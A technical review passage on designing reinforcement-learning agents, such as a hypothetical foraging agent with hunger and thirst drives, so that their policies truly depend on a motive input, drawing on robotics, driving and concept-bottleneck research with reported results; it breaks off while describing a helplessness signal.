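A network with memory can rebuild the correlation during an episode. Suppose each episode starts at an energy level drawn uniformly from 20 to 100, and a meal refills energy completely. A forager that estimates its energy by counting steps and assumes it started at 60 is wrong by 20 points on average. After its first meal, its energy is 100 regardless of where it started, and its estimate is exact from then on. In this example, randomizing the starting energy helps only until the first meal.

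Sudden changes of need during training make the policy depend on the motive for the rest of the episode. Suppose energy has a 2% chance at each step of jumping to a random level, with no visible sign. If the forager estimates its energy by counting steps, the estimate will be wrong about 64% of the time after 50 steps, so it has to keep checking its energy reading. Designers should leave the jump itself out of the reward, because a drop from 80 to 30 would otherwise penalise whatever the forager was doing.

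Designers can check whether a link remains between the need and the policy's other inputs. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess a robot's instruction from a single camera frame. Once the classifier had seen the frame, the remaining uncertainty about the instruction was about 0.0000000016 on their LIBERO data, which had ten instructions, and 0.072 on their own pick-and-place dataset, which had 75. A forager's designers could train a classifier to guess the need from the camera image and the contents of the network's memory. They would need to score it on new episodes, because a classifier can memorise which need went with which frame. If it beats chance there, the other inputs still carry information about the need.

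### Relabelling stored experience

Many learning algorithms store each step the agent takes and train on it repeatedly. Designers can relabel a stored step by replacing the forager's needs with different ones and recalculating the reward. They can do this because they wrote the drive's equations and know how much a meal adds.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) presents the closest formal model. A reward machine is a small set of internal states, with known rules for how events change the state and what reward each state gives. In one example, an agent earns a reward for bringing coffee to an office. If it reaches the office without coffee, an ordinary learner learns only that going there is a poor way to get coffee. The paper's method also stores the same walk as if the agent had been carrying coffee, so the agent starts learning the delivery route before it has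 delivered anything.

After every action, the method adds one version of the experience for each internal state. For the forager, let o be what it sees, a its action, h its real needs and h̃ the substituted ones, with primes marking the next step:

$$(o,h,a,r,o',h')\;\longrightarrow\;(o,\tilde h,a,\;D(\tilde h)-D(\tilde h'),\;o',\tilde h')$$

One recorded meal then provides several lessons. As before, the table ignores the small loss at each step.

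| Version of the meal | Energy before | Water | Energy after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 60 | 70 | 84 | +16.0 |
| Relabelled as very hungry | 20 | 90 | 44 | +23.7 |
| Relabelled as full | 100 | 70 | 124 | −8.4 |

The camera image is the same in every row, so only the needs can explain the different rewards. A reward machine has a finite number of states, but energy varies continuously, so the designers would have to round energy into bands or sample a few levels for each stored step. They would also need an algorithm, such as DQN, that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. PPO, which Metoyer used for the agents with the reset action, learns from its own recent behaviour, so it cannot use relabelled steps directly.

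Relabelling is valid only if the need does not alter how the outside world responds. Toro Icarte and colleagues relied on this condition when they proved that their method finds an optimal policy if the learner stores its values in a table. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, state that when the world's responses do change, the learner may reuse a recorded step only for internal states with the same dynamics. In their simulated gene therapy, a patient's symptoms worsen with probability 0.75 per step until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, and then improve with probability 0.75. A step recorded before the change is therefore misleading about what happens after it.

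Several homeostatic agents break the condition for some needs, because those needs affect what the agent can do. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), an agent that is too tired cannot act until it has rested. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, some actions depend on energy. If designers relabelled a rested agent's walk to the pool as an exhausted agent's walk, the agent would wrongly learn that it can walk while exhausted. They could still relabel within the range of needs where the body works normally.

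If the forager has memory, the designers need to relabel whole episodes, because changing a single step leaves earlier readings in the network's memory that contradict it. They would have to choose a new starting level, recalculate every later reading, and end the episode early if the relabelled forager would have starved.

Some combinations of need and scene are impossible in normal operation. If energy falls by 1% per step, a forager 60 steps from the nearest food cannot have full energy. Relabelling can create this case, which gives the network practice in separating its need from its location but uses training time on a situation the forager will never meet. This makes sense if the designers expect conditions to change, for instance if a later version of the forager will use energy more slowly.

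### Command augmentation in driving

Researchers working on self-driving cars trained a network to imitate human drivers and gave it commands such as "turn left" alongside the camera image. The network often ignored the commands, so the researchers built a separate output layer for each one. In *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation*, Wang, Ścibior and Wood (2019) later looked for a way to do without the separate layers.

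Their model learns to generate both the command and the driving action from the camera image, the car's speed and hidden variables. On the road, the operator fixes the command and the model generates the action. They then added command augmentation, which copies recorded driving and changes the command. For each moment on a straight road, they added copies in which the car was told to turn but stayed in its lane. For each turn at a junction, they added a copy in which the car turned without a command to turn.

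The table gives the share of simulated trips that reached their destination. All training took place in one town. For the last two columns, the testers replaced 10% of the commands at random.

| Model | Training town | New town | Training town, some wrong commands | New town, some wrong commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command as an ordinary input | 56% | 32% | 13% | 7% |
| Separate output layers | 73% | 54% | 16% | 11% |
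| Separate layers and hand-written rules | 84% | 61% | 19% | 10% |
| Hidden-variable model | 88% | 71% | 18% | 11% |
| Hidden-variable model with augmentation | not reported | not reported | 83% | 65% |

The improvement in obedience to ordinary commands came from the hidden-variable model. Augmentation taught the car when to disobey, for example when a command would send it into a wall.

Using this procedure on a forager could therefore cause bypass. If the designers took a recorded meal, changed "hungry" to "thirsty" and kept eating as the correct action, they would train the forager to eat regardless of its need. To make the forager rely more on its need, they would have to give each altered copy either the action that suits the new need or a recalculated reward from which the forager can learn that action. Keeping the original action is suitable when something should outrank hunger, such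 as the danger of falling when a bush is on the edge of a cliff.

### Task scrubbing

Where designers cannot easily collect new scenes, they can try to make the misleading cue harder for the network to use. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robots on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. The angle revealed the task, so the robots did not need their instructions. The researchers then tested each instruction with the other task's angle. When the angles differed most, the robot model π0 attempted the task that matched the angle in 99% of these tests and never completed the requested one.

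To see which input was winning inside the network, they defined an action margin. Let h be the network's internal activity just before it produces an action in a crossed case. Let c_task be its average activity in training scenes with the same instruction, and c_cue the average in training scenes with the same angle. The margin is

$$\frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

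The margin is positive when the activity looks more like that of a robot doing the task paired with the camera angle. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, a higher margin was associated with more frequent shortcuts (rank correlation 0.83). Researchers can calculate the margin without running the robot.

Gerigk and colleagues then used attention knockout, which stops the action part of the network from using one source of information at one layer. If the margin falls, that source was promoting the shortcut. Images pushed the network towards the shortcut in the early layers. The instruction could counteract this in later layers, but only weakly in the models that took shortcuts most.

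A remedy called task scrubbing adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual features. Training improves the classifier while also changing the visual features to make it fail. Because the features keep changing, the instruction becomes the more stable guide to the task. Classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the features, so the information had not been removed.

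| Model and misleading cue | Crossed cases: success | Crossed cases: shortcut | Familiar cases: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, camera angle | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0, camera angle | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5, camera angle | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| π0, background colour | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| π0.5, background colour | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |

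For π0.5 with the camera angle, scrubbing worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the robot still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. The averages don't show this difference. The method also worked on a real two-armed robot, though with only one training run per condition. All the experiments involved just two tasks.

Gerigk and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, penalising the network for attending to the image. They tracked the "language share", which compares how far instructions and visual cues shift the network's internal activity. The share rose above 90% in every model, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed cases and π0.5 in 79%. The share ignores the direction of each shift, so a large response towards the wrong task would count as much as a correct one. A forager's designers could make the same mistake if they rewarded it for responding strongly to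 hunger without checking how it responded.

To scrub information about need from a forager, designers would attach a classifier that guesses the need, which is easy because they know the need exactly. Unlike a camera angle, which has nothing to do with the robot's task, a full bush may both predict hunger and show where the food is, so scrubbing it could make food harder to find. If the forager has memory, the memory would need scrubbing too, and it might also hold the route home.

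Choosing the strength of the scrubbing is also difficult. In the camera-angle experiments, Gerigk and colleagues used strengths from 0.5 for π0 to 12 for a smaller model, and chose them partly by the results on crossed cases. In a simulated field, designers who can build crossed cases for tuning can usually add them to the training instead.

### Learning actions before instructions

The factorised policy of Xu and colleagues, called BayesVLA, separates what the robot could do from what it should do. With a need in place of an instruction, the formula is

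$$\pi(a\mid o,m)\;\propto\;\pi^{p}(a\mid o)\,L(m\mid o,a)$$

The first factor is the probability of each action in the scene when the need is unknown. The second measures how well each action fits the need. Suppose eating and drinking are equally likely under the first factor, and the likelihood of thirst under the second is 0.1 for eating and 0.9 for drinking. A thirsty forager then drinks with probability 0.9.

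The factorisation does not remove a correlation in the training data. If foragers in such scenes usually ate, the first factor might give eating a probability of 0.95. With the same second factor, a thirsty forager would still eat with probability 0.68. A more accurate second factor could overcome this, but the scenes that skew the first factor towards eating also provide little training for the second.

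Xu and colleagues train the first factor without instructions, then freeze it and train added layers that receive the instruction. They argue that the second stage has to use the instruction to reduce the loss further. But the information bound still limits how much the instruction can reduce the loss, so the incentive to use it can be tiny. The added layers also receive visual features, and can reduce the loss by using those instead.

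On a pick-and-place test with familiar objects and random instructions, BayesVLA succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 48% for π0.5 and 26% for π0. BayesVLA also used a pretrained grasping model, so the factorisation does not explain the whole difference. In an ablation that trained the movements after a grasp in a single stage, success stayed at 84% with familiar objects but fell from 60% to 48% with unfamiliar containers. When the instruction named a different object in a familiar LIBERO scene, BayesVLA succeeded in only 10% of trials, compared with 1% for π0.5.

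The group's later method, APT, uses the same training order but doesn't freeze what was trained in the first stage. Xu and colleagues first train the action module, the part of the network that generates movements, on images and movements alone. They then add layers that receive language and train everything together. The table compares this two-stage training with training the same design all at once.

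| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Action module first | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

This is better evidence than the BayesVLA comparison that the order of training helps, and the order also helped in two other common designs. The benefit is surprising because a policy that first learns without a signal might be expected to keep ignoring it. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that an untrained action module quickly picks up visual shortcuts and sends harmful updates back into the pretrained language model. A small forager has no language model to protect, so part of the benefit might not carry over.

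Designers would also need recordings of both hungry and thirsty foragers, so that the action module can learn that eating and drinking are both possible at the same spot. A forager trained on reward without its needs as input would tend to settle on whichever action earns more reward on average. If designers added the needs later, it would have to return to an action it had stopped trying.

### Penalising responses in the wrong direction

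Q-Align DT, the method that Yang and Zhang developed for agents with target scores, compares the policy's action with the one it would choose under a slightly different target. Let δ be the change in target, Q the estimated value of the original action and Q^δ that of the new one. The penalty is

$$\begin{cases}|Q^{\delta}-Q| & \text{if } \operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,(Q^{\delta}-Q)<0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

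If a higher target lowers the action's value from 5 to 3, the penalty is 2. If the value rises to 7 instead, there is no penalty.

Under this formula, a policy also incurs no penalty if its action stays the same when the motive changes, so the penalty rules out wrong responses but doesn't prevent the policy from ignoring the motive. It may work in practice because a trained network is seldom completely insensitive to the motive. The penalty then corrects the network's small wrong responses, while imitation strengthens its small right ones.

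Removing the added convolution layer, which mixes information from neighbouring steps, raised the average target error from about 9.1 to 12.8 points, still well below the ordinary Decision Transformer's 21.4. The agent also followed its targets less closely, especially low ones, when Yang and Zhang trained the value estimates on the recordings and then held them fixed. On two of the nine tasks, both with a one-legged hopper, the redesigned network of Tanaka and colleagues followed its targets more closely than Yang and Zhang's agent did.

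Yang and Zhang also tested whether the response was useful. They used only the target score to try to make the simulated runner HalfCheetah run at particular speeds, a task it had not trained for. Q-Align DT averaged −142, where 0 would be close to perfect, while the other methods that follow target scores averaged between −755 and −1,299.

For a forager, the designers would have to specify how hunger should change eating. While energy is below its set point and thirst stays the same, more hunger should never make eating less likely. They could combine this rule with a reward for acting differently under different needs, like the one in Fumarola and Ruan's full design. With that reward alone, a forager that drank when hungry and ate when thirsty would earn as much as one that ate when hungry and drank when thirsty. The rule excludes the forager that mixes up its needs, and the reward excludes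 one that never responds to them.

### What greater dependence can cost

A policy that depends more on one input may make poorer use of another. Xu and colleagues tested LangForce, which rewards actions that the instruction helps to explain, on altered LIBERO scenes. When the instruction named a different object, LangForce succeeded in 21% of trials on average, compared with under 1% for π0.5. When the instruction stayed the same but the objects moved, LangForce succeeded in about 7%, compared with 21% for π0.5. They suspect that LangForce relied so heavily on language that it underused visual input. APT reached about 27% on both tests, so the trade-off can be avoided.

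Decorrelation can also discard useful information. For example, a forager's energy reading might have a typical error of 5 units, while its memory estimate has an independent error of 1. Combining them well gives an error of just under 1. If random jumps in training make the memory estimate useless, the forager learns to rely on the reading alone, and its error in ordinary use is 5. Designers with a noisy sensor must choose between a forager that feeds itself precisely and one that responds when they change the reading.

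### The nearest work on drive-based agents

Two tasks in *Neural Networks With Motivation* show what a test of these methods would have to separate, although the paper did not set out to test any of them. In one, an agent moved through four rooms, each of which met a different need. Each need grew until the agent visited the room that met it. If needs could grow large enough, the best plan was a circuit of all four rooms. Networks that received their needs as inputs found the circuit when it was the best plan. When the researchers trained the networks again with those inputs set to zero, only 1 of 41 learned the circuit, although it was the best plan in three quarters of the runs.

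The needs evidently helped the networks find the circuit. But an agent can follow the circuit using only its position, so a trained network could have stopped using its needs. *Neural Networks With Motivation* scaled the four need inputs to vary three times as much as the 36 position inputs, to balance the influence of the two groups, but this does not guarantee that the trained network uses both.

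The other task came closer to decorrelation. An agent had to visit certain cities on a road network by the shortest route, with a separate need for each city. In tests on 50 random sets of three cities, it took the shortest route 82% of the time. It could not tell from its position which cities remained, so it must have used its needs. The experiment had no comparison group whose needs followed from position, so the result does not show how much the random sets contributed.

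Researchers could use the four-room task to test the effect of random jumps in the needs directly. They could train one group of networks with jumps and one without, then place each trained agent in the same position with different needs and see whether it chooses a different room.

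## Network designs that make the motive harder to ignore

Designers can also change how the motive enters the network. If energy is one input among many, training can remove its influence by shrinking a few weights. If energy instead selects between separate parts of the network, it keeps its influence until those parts become alike. Every design can become motive-blind under some setting of its weights, but training can reach such a setting much more easily in some designs than in others.

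### Six designs and the settings that defeat them

In the table, o stands for the forager's other inputs, m for its motive and h for the activity in a layer of the network. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries.

| Design | Formula | When the policy is motive-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the motive to the other inputs | h = W·o + U·m + b | The weights U are zero |
| Scaling and shifting features (FiLM) | h′ = γ(m) ⊙ h + β(m) | γ and β are constant |
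| Multiplying at every layer | hₗ₊₁ = f(Wₗ·hₗ) ⊙ eₗ(m) | Every eₗ is constant |
| Generating the policy's weights | action = F(o; H(m)) | H always gives the same weights |
| Separate branches | action = Aₘ(J(o)) | The branches are identical |
| Separate value estimates | Q = Σ wᵢ(m)·Qᵢ(o,a) | All the estimates rank actions alike, or one outweighs the rest |

*Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of robots that use touch and force, describes FiLM as a lightweight way for one input to amplify, suppress or shift the features that produce an action. The fourth design uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the policy's weights. In *Hyperfastrl* (2026), the hypernetwork generates every weight of both the policy and the value network. Under the definition in *HyperVLA* (2025), it can also generate only some of the weights. The policy then has another way to ignore the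 motive, because it can rely only on the shared weights, which the hypernetwork doesn't generate.

In the first four designs, the motive acts through trained weights, which weight decay pushes towards zero. Designers commonly start FiLM layers with γ at 1 and β at 0 so that adding the layer changes nothing at first, which also means the motive has no effect through that layer at the start of training.

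Multiplication can still make a motive easier to learn in the parity problem, where the correct direction depends on both the forager's need and the layout. Let x be +1 when the bush is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and let m be +1 for hunger and −1 for thirst. The correct direction is m times x, which a FiLM layer computes directly by setting γ to m. A single layer that only adds x and m gets no signal at the start of training to strengthen either weight.

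Hidden layers remove part of this disadvantage. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) considers a policy whose actions must change sign with the context. Networks that take the context as an extra input can make this switch, but they can only approximate general multiplication with piecewise linear functions.

A motive that is easier to use still competes with other cues. Suppose a worn path always points the right way and its signal is as large as m times x. Gradient descent from zero weights then makes each signal contribute half the output, as in the linear model of two competing inputs. If only the motive is flipped, the two halves cancel and the forager has no preference.

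### Driving commands as inputs and as switches

*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) introduced the driving network in which the command selects one of four output branches, and compared it with a network that received the command as an ordinary input. Both learned from two hours of human driving in a simulated town. The first two columns of results give the share of 50 trips that reached their destination, and the last gives the turns missed by a small robotic truck in a residential area.

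| Network | Training town | New town | Turns missed by the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% | not reported |
| Command as an input | 78% | 52% | 11.1% |
| Command as a switch | 88% | 64% | 0% |

Codevilla and colleagues note that a network that receives commands as an input "is not forced to take the commands into account". But their network of this kind must have followed many of them, because it reached its destination in the training town about four times as often as the network without commands. A network that used commands to switch between branches did better still, though with only 50 trips per town, chance could explain its lead in either town. Wang and colleagues reran the comparison and found the same order with larger gaps, which makes a real advantage for branching more likely.

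Another network received an arrow pointing to its destination at every step but completed only 24% of trips in the training town. The car tended to leave the road and head straight for the goal. The arrow evidently influenced the car, so a policy can rely strongly on a signal without using it well.

Designers of driving networks still have not settled on one design. According to *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), some newer networks join the command to the car's other inputs, while one called VAD plans a path for every command and then selects the matching path. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that simply adding the command to other features gives too little control. It also discusses a network that uses the command to rescale its features. Different commands visibly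 changed that network's attention, but the published work did not show that they controlled the car.

Branching also divides the training data. A forager with ten bands of energy and ten bands of water would need 100 branches. A million training steps would give each branch 10,000 steps if the forager visited every combination equally often. Suppose instead that it regulates itself well, so that each level independently stays in its usual band 95% of the time and spends the rest evenly in the other nine. A branch for any one combination of two unusual levels would then get only about 31 steps, even though these branches handle the emergencies in which the forager most needs to respond correctly.

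If the forager always arrives at bushes hungry and at pools thirsty, the hungry branch never trains at a pool. A swap test that replaces thirst with hunger at a pool would probably change the action, because the branches differ, but the hungry branch would not have been trained to choose a sensible action there. Branches are therefore a more reliable way to keep the network from ignoring the motive than to train it to respond appropriately.

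### Comparisons of scaling and multiplication

In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) trained agents to aim for a target, either a total reward or an estimate of how much better an action is than usual. Their network multiplied an encoding of the target into each intermediate layer. It collected more reward than a network that received the target as an ordinary input, in both HalfCheetah and the one-legged hopper.

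Kumar and colleagues state that the design "prevents the policy network from ignoring the input target values". The formula does not guarantee this, because the encoding can become constant. Their learning curves measure reward, which is only indirect evidence of reliance on the targets. Results were also usually close to the targets, but the targets were drawn from a distribution that followed the agent's own results during training. An agent that ignored its target would also come close if the targets stayed near its usual score.

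The redesigned Decision Transformer of Tanaka and colleagues provides better evidence, because they measured how far agents were from a wide range of targets. The original network gave the remaining target little attention, because the target has to share a fixed total with states and actions. The redesign adds a separate attention step that covers only the remaining targets. It also applies FiLM to each state s, using the remaining target R at that step:

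$$s'=(1+\gamma(R))\odot\text{norm}(s)+\beta(R)$$

Here "norm" rescales the state's features to a standard range. The table gives the average distance from the target in points.

| Recordings used for training | Task | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Ant | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| Varied | HalfCheetah | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| From a half-trained policy | Ant | 37.3 | 26.3 |
| From a half-trained policy | HalfCheetah | 36.9 | 36.3 |

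The design helped greatly when the recordings were varied, but hardly at all on HalfCheetah when they came from a half-trained policy. A better connection apparently cannot make up for a lack of examples showing what different targets require.

Tanaka and colleagues also tested each addition alone on the varied recordings. With the ant, FiLM alone left 19% of the original error and separate attention alone left 42%. With the hopper, they left 59% and 93%. Reserving attention for a signal does not ensure that the signal affects the network's output, because the network can still shrink the information that the attention step passes on.

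Recent comparisons in other tasks generally favour FiLM, though they measure performance instead of reliance and none uses a drive or emotion:

| Work | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Evo-World* (2026) | Predicted motion, for a robot | 91.1% success with FiLM, 86.4% with cross-attention, 53.2% with joining |
| *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) | A summary of the physical dynamics, for a humanoid | Average return of 316 with FiLM, 210 with joining |
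| *SAINT* (2025) | The state of the environment | FiLM clearly ahead in one environment, all designs similar in another |

The FiLM figure in *Evo-World* is the model's highest recorded result, so the true advantage may be smaller.

Hypernetworks are more flexible than FiLM, but that flexibility may not help. *PC3D* (2026), which trains teams of agents, prefers FiLM to a hypernetwork variant and suggests the variant was too weakly constrained. Hypernetworks can also slow training and use more memory. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks*, adding one made training 79.2% slower and raised peak memory use by 21.7%.

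### When the same signal has two routes

Adding a FiLM layer may achieve nothing if the network also receives the signal in another form. *How Force Enters Matters* (Lee, 2026) tested this on a robot arm that uses a suction cup to pick up cases of battery cells. The arm must stop descending when it touches a case, because more than 15 newtons of force could damage the cells. Its camera cannot show the height of the stack precisely enough, so the robot needs force readings.

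Lee trained one policy with force readings as an ordinary input. Instead of the raw readings, a second policy received a few values calculated from them, such as contact and the amount of force, through FiLM. Lee then inserted force readings into recorded moments of descent and measured how much of the downward movement the policy cancelled. A value above 100% means the arm would move back up.

| Policy | Cancelled at 8 newtons | Cancelled at 12 newtons |
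|---|---|---|
| Force as an ordinary input | 36% | 28% |
| FiLM only | 31% | 115% |
| FiLM plus the ordinary input | 42% | 30% |
| FiLM only, trained on shuffled values | about 0% | about 0% |

All four policies imitated the demonstrations about equally well, so the training error did not reveal these differences. When the raw readings were still present, changing the FiLM values alone had no effect on the movement. In a separately trained pair, changing the FiLM values cancelled 7% of the descent in the policy with the raw readings and 76% in the policy without them.

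Lee calls this bypass, but the policy bypassed only the new connection. It still responded to force through the ordinary input. A forager's designers could make a similar mistake by adding energy through FiLM while leaving the old energy input in place. A tester who changed only the FiLM copy might then wrongly conclude that energy has no effect.

Removing the old input worked for force because the robot had no other way to tell how hard it was pressing. A forager that lost an input could still estimate its energy from memory.

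A force of 12 newtons was well outside the range the policy had learned from, so the response's growth with force comes from the arithmetic of scaling. In a forager, the same arithmetic might strengthen the search for food during unusually severe hunger, but it would amplify a wrong response just as readily.

On the real robot, the FiLM policy stopped by itself in all nine attempts, while the ordinary policy pressed until a safety system intervened in all three of its attempts. However, this FiLM policy was a different trained copy from the one in the table, and its measured response was much weaker, rising from 3% at 8 newtons to 13% at 12. The strong response in the table therefore does not explain the nine successes, which Lee attributes partly to a learned habit of approaching slowly, pressing deliberately and retreating.

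### Separate value estimates under a fixed rule

Designers can keep the motive out of the trained parts altogether. They train one value estimate for each need and combine the estimates by a rule they write themselves:

$$Q(o,m,a)=\sum_i w_i(m)\,Q_i(o,a)$$

Training changes each estimate Qᵢ but cannot change the weights wᵢ. If each weight can reach 1 while the others drop to 0, every estimate has sole control at some level of need. The forager can then make the same choice at every level only if all the estimates favour the same action. If the weights never reach 0, this can also happen when one estimate is large enough to outweigh the others, as an inflated module can, though this is less likely when each estimate learns only from its own reward. Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent does not weight its scores by need. It adds them with equal weights and takes the needs as inputs whose effect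 is learned in training.

The designers have to get the weights right. For the forager's drive, a small gain in energy reduces the drive by (100−e)/D per unit, and a small gain in water reduces it by (100−w)/D. These are natural weights if each estimate predicts units of food or water. With energy at 60 and water at 70, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6. The rule gives a meal of 24 units a value of 19.2 and a drink of the same size a value of 14.4. The true drive reductions are 16.0 and 9.6, so the rule is right to rank the meal first.

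The rule fails when the forager is full. At an energy of 100, the rule gives food a weight of 0, as if eating were harmless, although a meal would increase the drive by 8.4. Training will not correct this, but designers could by using a more complicated rule.

A fixed rule can also cause indecision. Suppose a forager stands at a fork where one trail leads to food worth 10 and the other to water worth 10, and it can take only one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the food estimate for waiting one step is 9, because that estimate is based on taking the food trail next. The water estimate is also 9, based on taking the water trail instead. With equal weights, waiting scores 9 and each trail scores 5, so the forager keeps waiting until one need has more than 90% of the weight.

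Designers can avoid this mistake by training the estimates on the action the whole agent takes next, instead of the action that would best serve each need alone. But the estimates then depend on the weights used in training, and may be wrong if designers later change them.

Unlike branches, which divide the data, separate estimates can learn from the same experience. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes HORDE, a 2011 system that had one value function per goal and used experience gathered for one goal to train the others. A later method, Universal Value Function Approximators, replaced these functions with a single network that receives the goal as an input. This let agents generalise to new goals, but such a network can also learn to ignore the goal.

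### Need-based attention in a foraging agent

*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) tests a hand-written rule in an agent with simulated needs. The agent must find food and water on a six-by-six grid. It also has a suffocation need, which grows while it stands on water but cannot kill it. The agent uses active inference, meaning it updates its beliefs about its body and plans actions that should bring its readings close to preferred levels.

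Each internal reading is correct only some of the time, and the agent has limited precision to divide among four channels, one of which carries no information about any need. The baseline agent reads every channel correctly 65% of the time. The attentive agent reads the channel for the need it believes is most urgent correctly 90% of the time, and each of the other channels about 57% of the time.

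The attentive agent survived 41.4% of its 60-step trials, compared with 19.9% for the baseline. An agent that focused on its *least* urgent need did worse than the baseline, so the benefit did not come from uneven attention alone. About half of the benefit disappeared when the planner did not account for the changed precision.

Grimbly and colleagues leave open whether an agent would learn the same rule by itself. One of their comparisons suggests it might not if trained in easy layouts, where hunger was usually the main problem. There, an agent that always attended to hunger survived as often (83%) as one whose attention depended on need, so learning the rule would bring no survival benefit. When hunger and thirst took turns as the main problem, need-based attention raised survival by 23.5 percentage points over constant attention to hunger, which would give an agent a much stronger incentive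 to learn the rule.

A hand-written rule avoids that learning problem but depends on the quality of its input, which here is the agent's beliefs about its needs rather than their true levels. If the agent wrongly believes that thirst is most urgent, it gets less reliable readings of hunger, so it could take longer to correct its mistake. The experiments did not test badly mistaken beliefs.

### Forcing decisions through named variables

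A concept bottleneck is a network that first estimates a set of named quantities and then makes its decision from those alone. A forager's network might estimate hunger, thirst and the directions of the nearest bush and pool. This limits which information reaches the decision stage, but that stage can still ignore hunger by giving it no weight.

Information can also get around the bottleneck. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes networks with a side channel, through which the second stage also receives unnamed features of the input. A forager with such a channel could choose between food and water based on the scenery, regardless of its hunger variable.

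The named variables can carry extra information, which is called leakage. Suppose the hunger estimate is 0.81 near a bush and 0.83 near a pool. Both values mean "hungry", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the places apart. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each component to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, one component could encode the entire input.

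*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in the variable "young", where it helps to predict that a person is male. This leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly affect performance. Restricting the variables to yes or no reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty when a component differs from the value predicted from its concept label alone.

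A forager's designers have an advantage because they know its energy exactly and can put the reading straight into the bottleneck, where training cannot add anything to it. The learned variables are still a risk. For example, the estimate of the bush's direction could also carry a step count that the second stage uses instead of the energy reading.

Measuring leakage is not enough to detect bypass. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four types of model on leakage, which is how much their concept estimates revealed about the answer beyond what the true concepts reveal. One type, ECBM, scored almost zero because it made its predictions from the image instead of its concepts. A motive variable could also have a low leakage score because the policy never uses it.

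*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests on a model's predictions to detect leakage, which is when the model relies on information other than the concepts themselves. The first retrains the model with shuffled concept labels, so any accuracy above chance must come through another route. The second replaces all the model's concept estimates with their true values. If accuracy falls, that suggests the model had relied on other information in the estimates. The tests showed strong leakage in one earlier model and no sign of it in the paper's own design. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that correcting a leaky model's concepts by hand can make its answers worse.

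There is less evidence from agents. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent that plays the board game Go through a set of numbered concepts, with no measurable loss of performance. Removing the most common concept, active in 33.0% of positions, lowered the agent's win rate by only 9.4 percentage points, while removing another, active in 15.4%, lowered it by 48.2 points. Similarly, logging how often an agent is "hungry" would reveal little about how much hunger affects its success. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis on such agents, leaves open whether leakage could make their bottlenecks obsolete.

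Sealing every leak can also reduce performance. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is often necessary, because designers rarely name everything a task requires. If a forager's bottleneck has no variable for thorns, a perfectly sealed network cannot avoid them. He proposes allowing extra information but also training the network to perform well when all its named variables have their true values. That would not by itself stop a forager from ignoring hunger, because its energy reading is already correct throughout training.

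*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists side channels among the proposed remedies for leakage, since they give the extra information a separate path. For the forager, a side channel could keep that information out of the named variables but also make it easy for the policy to bypass hunger. Designers who need a side channel for information about thorns could combine it with decorrelation.

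## What an audit of the motive variable can show

A log can show that a motive variable is correlated with behaviour, but finding out whether it causes the behaviour requires changing the variable. A recent agent with a readable "helplessness" signal illustrates the difference.

### A readable helplessness signal

*The Agency Circuit* (Shahid, 2026) describes an agent that crosses a 20-by-20 grid with a patch of 25 punishing cells in the middle. A reinforcement learner can get stuck in the patch because every action there brings a penalty and none looks worth trying. Shahid adds a helplessness signal and a rule that acts on it, and writes that exposing the signal as a symbol enables "transparent analysis of the agent's decision-making process".

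A recurrent network takes in the agent's last 50 steps and outputs a helplessness level h between 0 and 1. It learns to predict how much punishment the next 20 steps will bring. The system then reduces h by a "control value" c:

$$h_{\text{eff}}=h\,(1-c)$$

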